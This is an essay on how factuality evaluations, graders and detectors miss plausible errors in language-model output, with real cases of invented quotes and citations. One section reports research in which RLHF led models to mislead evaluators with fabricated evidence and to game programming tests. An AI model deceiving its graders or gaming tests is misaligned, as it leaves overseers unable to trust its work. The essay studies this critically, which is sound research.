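Evaluators can also check real conversations without waiting for users to complain. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) introduced AuthenHallu, a set of 400 conversations from a large public collection of chats. Annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the exchanges, and in 60% of those about maths and numbers. The models were old and the sample was small, but the count didn't depend on users noticing errors. The same is true of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study of PRISM.

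In the most direct check of quotations, a BBC study published in February 2025, journalists asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news and reviewed the answers. They found significant problems of some kind in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had been altered or did not appear in the article.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger study that October. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31% of answers, and major problems with accuracy in 20%. The reviewers could compare quotes with the original articles, so they could catch a misquote even if it sounded natural. In deciding which problems were "significant", they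 judged how severe a problem was rather than whether a reader would have noticed it.

Together, these tests count wrong dates, misused references and altered quotes, so most of the well-known factuality evaluations do include plausible errors. But none of the tests gives an error more weight when it is less likely to be caught, so all of them are open to the criticism that they underweight errors nobody catches.

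### How user-flagged samples select errors

The case that factuality evaluations underweight plausible errors nobody checks is stronger when developers choose prompts because users complained. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it called the model its "most factual" yet, citing results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. On these prompts, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

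A conversation enters such a sample when a user notices an earlier model's error, either because it looks wrong or because they check, and takes the trouble to report it. OpenAI then removes identifying details, gives the prompt to the new model and has a grader check the new answer.

Suppose 10,000 conversations contain errors. In 1,000 of them at least one error is salient, and in the other 9,000 all the errors are plausible. Users notice something wrong in 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, and report a tenth of what they notice. The sample will contain 60 conversations from the first group and 45 from the second. Conversations with a salient error were 10% of the 10,000 but are 57% of the sample.

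The filter affects the final score less than this suggests, because it applies to prompts and not to the errors in the new answers. If a user asked for a biography of Tarrowby and reported the gardening prize, the new model may leave out the prize but still give the wrong year. A grader who checks every claim will count that error, even though no user flagged it. The prompt may even be good for finding plausible errors, because a model that invented a prize for an obscure doctor probably had little other information about her.

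The sample is still likely to miss some kinds of request. People report errors on subjects they know, as the expert on Italian comics did in PRISM, or errors they find when they use the answer. They are less likely to notice errors on unfamiliar subjects. If models make different mistakes on those subjects, checking every claim in the flagged conversations won't reveal them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports whether new answers in user-flagged conversations contain any error and whether they repeat the specific error the user flagged. The second measure excludes errors that users missed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors "significantly less often".

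We would expect that pattern if OpenAI had mainly removed the errors that users notice, but the way the sample is built could produce it on its own. Two equally good models might each make an error in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with 40 of those conversations in common. If the sample consists of the first model's 100 failures, and both models give the same answers when tested again, the first will fail all 100 and the second only 40. The second model will appear to make 60% fewer errors because the evaluators selected cases where the first had already failed. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from "prior models", so comparisons with those models may favour the newer one.

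The best available check on whether flagged samples mislead comes from OpenAI, which updated the models behind ChatGPT in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results on three sets of prompts. The primary set represents ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, and the other two consist of user-flagged conversations and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On each set, a grading model with web access measured the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one error.

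The updated GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, reduced them by roughly 30% on the fact-heavy and user-flagged sets, and by over 60% on the high-stakes set. Both models therefore improved about as much on the user-flagged sample as on the broader set of fact-heavy conversations. If the user-flagged sample were badly distorted, the improvement on it would probably be larger.

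This is some evidence for Krycho's view that visible and hidden errors rise and fall together. But it comes from only two models and one developer, and OpenAI did not separate plausible errors from salient ones in any of the sets. If a quarter of the original errors were salient, a 60% fall in all errors could combine a 90% fall in salient errors with a 50% fall in plausible ones (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%).

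### Major errors and any errors

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested the model on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model look for major and minor errors. The claim-level error rate included both kinds, while the response-level error rate was the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's claim-level rate was 65% lower than o3's and its response-level rate was 78% lower.

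The hallucination section of the card doesn't define "major", but the wrong methotrexate dose would surely qualify and the graduation year probably would not. If the year were the only error in Tarrowby's biography, one claim in ten would be false, but the answer would pass at the response level. A biography with the wrong dose, the wrong year and an invented quote would count as one bad answer, the same as a biography with only the wrong dose.

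The word "major" refers to severity, so the measure can still count plausible errors. It leaves out minor errors, which may be the ones that Wachter and her co-authors worry about most.

This could leave out many answers. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of claims were false and 5.8% of answers had a major error. If each answer contained 20 claims and errors occurred independently, about 15% of answers would have at least one error (1 − 0.992²⁰), and about three-fifths of those would have only minor ones. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because errors in real answers tend to cluster, which would lower the 15%.

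OpenAI's response-level measures from 2026 count any error, so this objection applies only to the older results. However, an answer that improves from three errors to one still counts as flawed, so the share of flawed answers can fall less than the number of false claims, as the GPT-5.4 figures illustrate. Suppose GPT-5.2 wrote 100 answers with ten claims each, and 50 of the answers contained 120 false claims between them. If GPT-5.4 made 80 false claims in 41 answers, it would have a third fewer false claims but only 18% fewer flawed answers. The claim-level figure better describes the improvement for a reader who catches none of the errors, but the response-level figure matters more to someone who needs every detail to be right.

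### What developers disclose

OpenAI has changed its choice of sample several times. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, returned to sampling only conversations that users had flagged. In two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the only hallucination subsection also covers user-flagged cases.

| Release | Prompts in the hallucination results | What OpenAI counted |
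|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic, FActScore, LongFact, SimpleQA | False claims, answers with a major error, wrong short answers |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | User-flagged | False claims, answers with any error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged | Answers with any error, repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged, high-stakes | False claims, answers with any error |
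| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | Answers with any error, repeats of the flagged error |

OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that the flagged samples are especially prone to hallucination, so their error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The warning covers how often errors occur, but not the fact that users notice some kinds more easily than others.

The samples also affect what OpenAI can tell the public. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that answers with at least one error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Those figures come from the medical, legal and financial prompts. Luna's improvement on these prompts was about twice its improvement on the fact-heavy prompts, which are closer to everyday use.

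One result in the July card depends on neither complaints nor difficult prompts, although it appears under alignment instead of hallucinations. OpenAI took a random sample of past text conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. Another model then labelled the replies for misbehaviour, including "fabricated facts". OpenAI's wording suggests that fabricated facts became more common. The company was not very concerned, because the overall rate was very low and the model that judged this category was known to have low precision, so many of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

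A random sample is better for studying errors that nobody reports. But "fabricated facts" may not cover all false statements, because concealing uncertainty and misrepresenting whether work was complete had their own categories. A low-precision judge can also miss errors, so the very low rate doesn't show that wrong dates and quotes were rare.

The most widely seen hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra may measure errors about the model's own capabilities rather than about the world. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a table of alignment results. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation". The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is about three, so this is probably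 the same test. If so, it measures errors such as claiming to have a tool that the model lacks, and a model could improve on it without making fewer errors about facts such as graduation years.

OpenAI also changed the figure after publication. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement for *Fortune* in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test set-up, and that it had changed the numbers to represent its best estimate.

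Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI evaluation at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and "doesn't even include the number of test items". The number matters for interpreting the change. With 240 items, Astra would have failed ten in one version and five in the other, and a few borderline cases could explain the difference. With 10,000 items, it would have failed 420 and then 200, a difference too large for a few borderline cases to explain. Without a description of the items, outsiders also can't tell whether the errors were plausible, or even whether they were factual errors.

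Anthropic divides the subject differently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of whether the model goes along with a false premise, gives in to pressure to assert what it believes is false, or misrepresents material it is given. Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It resisted pressure to assert falsehoods in 95.4% of cases.

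The false-premise test resembles the Moses illusion, with the model as the reader. A model that passes is less likely to carry a plausible error from the user's question into its answer. The tests of misrepresented material cover cases such as a model describing a file that nobody attached. The user can often recognise that error at once, but not if they believe they attached the file. Neither kind of test would show whether the model invents a graduation year in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

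Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 relied more on named benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. The SimpleQA Verified questions are public, so outsiders can inspect them, test other models on them and see which wrong answers look ordinary. The tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra list dozens of results in coding, science and other areas, but none for SimpleQA, LongFact or FACTS.

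## Do human and automated graders catch plausible errors?

When a grader misses an error, the evaluation counts a false claim as true. If the grader missed the same share of every kind of error, comparisons between models would still be fair, because every measured error rate would be too low by the same proportion. Comparisons can become unfair if the grader misses plausible errors more often than salient ones. Suppose two models each get 10 claims in 100 wrong. The first model's errors are all salient, the second's are all plausible, and the grader catches 95% of salient errors but only 60% of plausible ones. The first model's measured error rate is 9.5% and the second's is 6%, which is more than a third lower, although the second model's errors are just as common and harder for readers to spot.

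### Human graders

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a smaller sample themselves.

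| Tone of the answer | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowd workers reported the fewest in them. Even if every report was correct, the workers caught only about 9% of the flawed assertive answers, compared with 21% of the ordinary ones and 57% of the cautious ones. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 300 answers and concede that their own ratings may be biased. But workers in Park and colleagues' 2025 experiment also reported fewer errors in confidently worded arguments.

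Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowd workers were more likely to call these factually wrong, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge each detail. If so, graders are most likely to miss a wrong graduation year when the rest of the biography is excellent.

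Many evaluations ask people only to choose the better of two answers, not to look for errors. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested which flaws count against an answer in such comparisons. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying length, grammar and the number of factual errors. The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers, so they resemble plausible errors. For example, one answer about stress recommended meditation with a professional "like John Zen". The major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

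The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with postgraduate degrees (the "experts"), and two models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two answers have ratings R₁ and R₂, then

expected score of answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as one and a tie as half. The table uses this formula to convert the published ratings into the expected score of a correct answer against a flawed one of the same length. A judge who was indifferent to the errors would give it 50%.

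| Judge | Against one minor error | Against about three minor errors | Against about three major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 52% | 58% | 59% |
| Experts | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| Claude-1 | 58% | 69% | 88% |

A single invented name or wrong number made almost no difference to either crowd workers or experts. Crowd workers penalised three major errors hardly more than three minor ones. They preferred long answers with major errors to correct answers half the length, and slightly preferred them to correct answers with bad grammar. Experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answers to those with major errors, but they judged far fewer pairs, so their figures are less certain.

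A judge can also notice an error but give it little weight. GPT-4's written explanations show that it sometimes detected major errors in a long answer and still chose that answer over a short, correct one. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 gave much more weight to factual errors, but crowd workers did not significantly improve. GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long obsolete, but human judges changed little between 2023 and 2026.

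### Model graders

Developers now leave most fact-checking to models. For GPT-5, OpenAI tested the web-searching grader it used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

This is good evidence that the grader was at least as careful as the people, but the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were false. If 10% were false, a useless grader that marked every claim true would agree with perfect human raters 90% of the time. The test also started from claims the grader had already extracted, so it could not reveal any the grader had missed. And if a person and the grader both accepted an invented quote, that counted as agreement.

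Planting errors in a text can show which ones people and models miss. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers on AI. They ran a checker built on GPT-5, in which one copy of the model looks for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, and another tries to remove false alarms. Over three runs on each paper, the checker found 60% of the planted mistakes.

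| Type of mistake | Share found |
|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |

The differences may be partly due to chance, since there were only 90 mistakes across four types. But the ranking makes some sense, because a model can check a derivation by reworking it from what is on the page, while a false statement in the text may not contradict anything else in the paper.

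Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. People examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). These came from 60 papers, each with at least one reported mistake that was potentially serious. Allowing for false alarms and missed mistakes, the average would be about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.6 = 6.5 mistakes per paper. That estimate assumes that the checker finds real mistakes as often as planted ones, and that its reports are as reliable in other papers as in those 60.

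All of these papers had passed peer review. Most of the mistakes were minor, and testing every cross-reference is not the best use of a reviewer's time, but some could have misled readers. For example, a 2018 paper described a dataset as containing 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. A reader who didn't know the dataset would have no reason to doubt the figure. The checker had no access to a search engine, so GPT-5 must have learned the right figure in training. A model can therefore catch a plausible error that experts have missed, but without a search engine it is unlikely to catch one about a fact as obscure as Ruth Tarrowby's graduation year.

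### Automatic detectors

Searching the web for every claim is slow and expensive, so researchers have also developed detectors that use only the question and the answer. Some use an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) tested four embedding models on pairs of answers, one true and one false. A model succeeded if it placed the true answer closer to the question than the false one, so guessing would succeed half the time.

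Models succeeded 88–97% of the time on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote. Marín then had someone without expertise answer 212 questions from memory on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. The same models succeeded only 69–78% of the time on these human-written errors. An *entailment model*, which judges whether one text follows from another, succeeded 57.5% of the time.

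Marín thinks HaluEval is easy because a model told to write something false leaves traces of the instruction in its text. But Marín also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, and the embedding models succeeded on 73–76% of those, about as often as on the human ones. So the instruction alone doesn't explain why HaluEval is easier. Marín's measurements show that HaluEval's false answers are much less similar to the true ones, which is a simpler explanation. One person wrote all the human errors, so another writer's might give different figures.

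Embeddings reflect an answer's topic and wording, not whether it is true. "Sydney" fits a question about the capital of Australia as well as "Canberra" does, and 1994 fits a question about when Tarrowby graduated as well as 1996 does. Marín tested such cases with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that each have a true answer and a common misconception. Given a random pair of one true and one false answer, the method based on similarity to the question favoured the true one only 37% of the time, and the entailment model did so only 31% of the time. The false answers in TruthfulQA tend to be short and definite, while the true ones are longer and more hedged. Some detectors may therefore overrate assertive text, as the crowd workers did.

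*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when language models were the detectors. It used 10,000 medical questions, each with a true answer and a false one written by a model. False answers closer in meaning to the truth were harder to detect. On the hardest group, the best model had an *F1 score* of 0.625. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that are flagged). A score of 0.625 is poor, because flagging every answer would score 0.667 if half of them were false.

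The score is low partly because Pandit and colleagues defined an answer as hard if it had fooled all three models used to sort the answers. Few of the false answers resemble a wrong dose. About 76% misinterpret the question, for instance by describing what vitamin C does when the question is whether it helps patients survive sepsis, and such an answer can be true. Detectors did better when Pandit and colleagues gave them relevant medical information or let them answer "not sure".

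### Why confident errors escape detection

Another family of detectors looks for signs that the model is uncertain. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe several of them. To calculate *semantic entropy*, for example, a program asks the model the same question many times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p is the probability of each group, then

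semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (p × ln p)

If each of DeepSeek's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday has a probability of one-third, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, which is a good reason to distrust all three. If DeepSeek had given the same wrong date every time, the entropy would be zero and the detector would not have flagged the answer.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer looks ordinary, so the method can catch plausible errors that a reader would accept. But it works only when the model is guessing, not when it has learned a wrong date or a "zombie statistic" from its training text. Li and colleagues combine several scores into one test, which makes detection more reliable across models and datasets. Their test has the same limitation, because each score depends on how much repeated answers differ.

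Checking whether a model's repeated answers disagree can also flag correct answers. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, used this check on questions about the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. Claude Sonnet 5's answers varied so much that the check flagged 94% of the correct ones. An evaluator who relied on it would still have had to look up nearly every answer.

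### What happens when training rewards missed errors

Graders' mistakes can also affect how models behave. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the original model to get high scores from the reward model. If raters notice the gardening prize but miss the wrong year, training discourages only the first error. If raters prefer answers full of specific details, training may even encourage the model to invent them.

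Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; in another, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to run only a few simple tests.

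They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
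|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. They spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so the increase was not due to less effort.

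Training removed many of the noticeable signs of error without removing the errors. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The untrained model sometimes gave nonsensical evidence, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently, and in one case an evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first.

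In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, outside researchers Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the experiment. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward models could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

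Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions, the one with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the corrected model's remaining errors may have been more persuasive than before. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they would be surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

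Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies have to shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to check a long document. Their own evaluators also lacked time, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is too long to read in the three minutes they had.

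The critics are right that we can infer little about well-run training from the size of the effect, and Wen's paper should have disclosed the missing passages. But the two sets of results are consistent. Accuracy stagnated when the reward could not depend on the truth, and improved when both models could see the evidence. A rater who never looks up graduation years lacks the evidence, just as the reward model did without a passage, so the conditions the critics call unrealistic may be quite common for errors of that kind. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

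### Checking each claim against a source

A good reply to much of this evidence is that a grader who looks up every claim doesn't need to find any of them surprising. A university's records contradict a wrong date of 1994 as clearly as one of 1724. In principle, then, an evaluation that splits answers into claims and checks each one should catch plausible and salient errors equally well.

Polat and colleagues' work on chemistry shows how well this can go. Their program extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and compares them with public databases. If a formula is wrong, the program gives the model the right one and asks it to correct its answer. A wrong formula looks ordinary to most readers, and models rarely get famous compounds wrong, but on recently added ones the error rate reached 58%. Leaving aside the few correct answers that a false alarm might spoil,

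error rate after checking = error rate before × (1 − share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors repaired)

For formulas, the program flagged 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those, so the expected error rate after repair was 22% × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 4.5%. The actual rate was 4%.

The program did much worse on other kinds of claim, nearly always because it missed errors. It flagged only 19% of the errors in formation energies. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the program caught almost none of these errors because the model wrote subscripts in characters the program could not read. The database can also be the wrong standard. Of the 116 band gap errors the program reported, 107 were correct values from experiments. The database listed calculated values, which are systematically lower.

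Ordinary prose is harder to check than a formula, because the grader has to find the relevant passage and then interpret it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these steps using 293 claims from existing fact-checking benchmarks. They first gave a small model a collection of little except the relevant evidence, and the search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the evidence settled them, even though it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model did not commit to a verdict, and in the other 18 it reached one that the system's safety rules then overturned.

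When the same system had to search full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model run more searches did not make up the loss. The model was far smaller than the models OpenAI uses as graders, so these figures don't carry over to them. But when Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical evidence, they also sometimes declined to decide or had their verdicts overturned.

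Source-checking also works only if someone has published the correct information. A page that copied a wrong graduation year for Tarrowby from a chatbot would mislead a grader as easily as a reader. For quotations, the measured error rate can depend entirely on how the grader scores those that can't be found.

Suppose a model produces 100 quotations. Twenty are invented and 80 are genuine, but only 60 of the genuine ones are online. A grader who counts every untraceable quotation as false will report an error rate of 40%, while one who leaves them out will report 0%. The true rate is 20%, but neither grader can find that out by searching the web more thoroughly.

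## How are invented quotes and personal details found after publication?

A grader who can't trace a quotation could ask the person who supposedly said it. After publication, that person sometimes comes across the text or is contacted by a reporter. Published cases therefore give some idea of who finds plausible errors and how long it takes. Accounts of these cases seldom include how many people read the false statement before the error was found, but some identify the editors or reviewers who missed it.

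### Quotes in a book and a newsletter

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs the non-profit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while researching and editing it. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 faulty quotes. Several well-known journalists had endorsed the book, and *Wired* had run an excerpt.

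Five days after the book came out, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the *New York Times*, asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quote from an anonymous researcher. Mullin then contacted some of the people quoted by name. They were not all equally sure they had been misquoted, according to his newspaper's story, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*. The technology journalist Kara Swisher replied that she "never said that". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett was just as certain, because the words contradicted her theory of emotion. But the philosopher Lee McIntyre found the ideas consistent with his work, and could say only that, to his knowledge, he had never used one of the phrases. A fourth quote was genuine but came from a radio interview, not the book that Rosenbaum cited.

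Rosenbaum says his editors caught the early hallucinations, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some errors that read smoothly. He also says AI "fixed" some quotes during editing. If so, checking each quote once at the start would not have been enough. But he has an interest in presenting the surviving errors as hard to catch. Mullin exposed the first one by asking for a citation, which an editor could also have done.

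Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, began writing a newsletter for the publisher Mediahuis in October 2025. An NRC investigation found fake quotes in 15 of his 53 pieces, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports "dozens" of fake quotes. They became known in March 2026, so some may have gone undetected for about five months.

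Menno van den Bos, a freelance reporter, became suspicious of a piece about a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* and contacted the magazine. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) explains that the piece contained made-up quotes from eight people. One of them, who wrote the CJR article, spent some time looking for an occasion when they might have said the words. People who talk in public for a living can't remember every remark, so even they may need to check whether a plausible quote is real.

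Vandermeersch himself had noticed some of the errors well before readers heard about them. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he writes that he knew some quotes were wrong and should have corrected them immediately, but NRC did it for him.

### Invented staff, appearances and authors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted at least five nonexistent EFF experts within two months, with ordinary names such as Sarah Chen and Emma Rodriguez. In a post that Techdirt republished in June 2026, the EFF's Josh Richman says he wrote to the site and got no reply, and that it soon published quotes from an invented EFF executive director. EFF staff know at once that Sarah Chen doesn't work there, but a stranger would have to look up the group's staff to doubt that she does.

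Peter Charley, an Australian journalist, describes how Google's Gemini credited him with public appearances he had never made (Charley, 2026). He caught the error before anyone published it. When he challenged the chatbot, it apologised and attributed the mistake to hallucination. Another user asking about Charley would have had little reason to challenge the same answer.

Sometimes someone other than the person quoted finds the problem. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) introduces a list of such incidents kept by *Press Gazette*, a British trade magazine. In one, the *Mississippi Free Press* published a column by a writer who didn't exist. The newspaper became suspicious only when the "writer" sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* caught another fake freelancer in the same way. Neither discovery depended on anything in the articles, so an equally false article might have gone undetected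 if its writer's paperwork had matched.

Tobitt also reports that the *New York Times* presented an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quote from him. This kind of error is close to the hardest for a reader to catch, because a fair summary of a politician's opinions contains nothing that would surprise someone who follows that politician.

### References in papers and reports

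Invented references should be easier to find, since anyone can search for the title, but somebody has to do the search. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, announced that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Reviewers had read and approved all of these papers but skipped the tedious work of checking the references, which GPTZero had a commercial reason to do.

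In June, Hale (2026) reported a similar embarrassment at the accounting firm KPMG in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that invented citations were becoming more common. The month before, South Africa had withdrawn a national AI policy after fake citations turned up in it.

Fortune (2026) describes a study of biomedical papers by Topaz, in which the vast majority of papers with hallucinated references had only one or two. If Loftus's experiment with the brown wallet is a guide, ten absurd references in a paper would make a reviewer suspicious, but one ordinary-looking reference among fifty would not.

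### Court filings, where an opponent checks

In a lawsuit, the other side reads every filing and gains by discrediting it. On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The defendants pointed out the errors five days later. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that an AI tool had revised the text and filed a correction the next day.

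However, as Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the correction deleted only the quotation marks and kept the false account of the law. For instance, the brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf nearly always share its financial interests, but that decision is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't mention the principle.

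Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to detect, because a search for the exact words would expose a fake quotation in seconds, but someone has to read the decision to reject a false paraphrase. The defendants read it and wrote to the court again. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will ordered him to pay $2,500.

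Other lawyers have also removed only the errors somebody noticed. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one who told a court that a clerk had caught fabricated quotes in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotes that were false or misrepresented the original decision.

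Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was unconfirmed. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases in the version of 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

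Charlotin sorts the errors into types, including invented cases, false quotations from real cases, and real cases that the filing misdescribes. Analyses of earlier versions of the database have counted these types. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found that 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. An analysis published by Social Science Space also ranked fabricated citations first among incidents up to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

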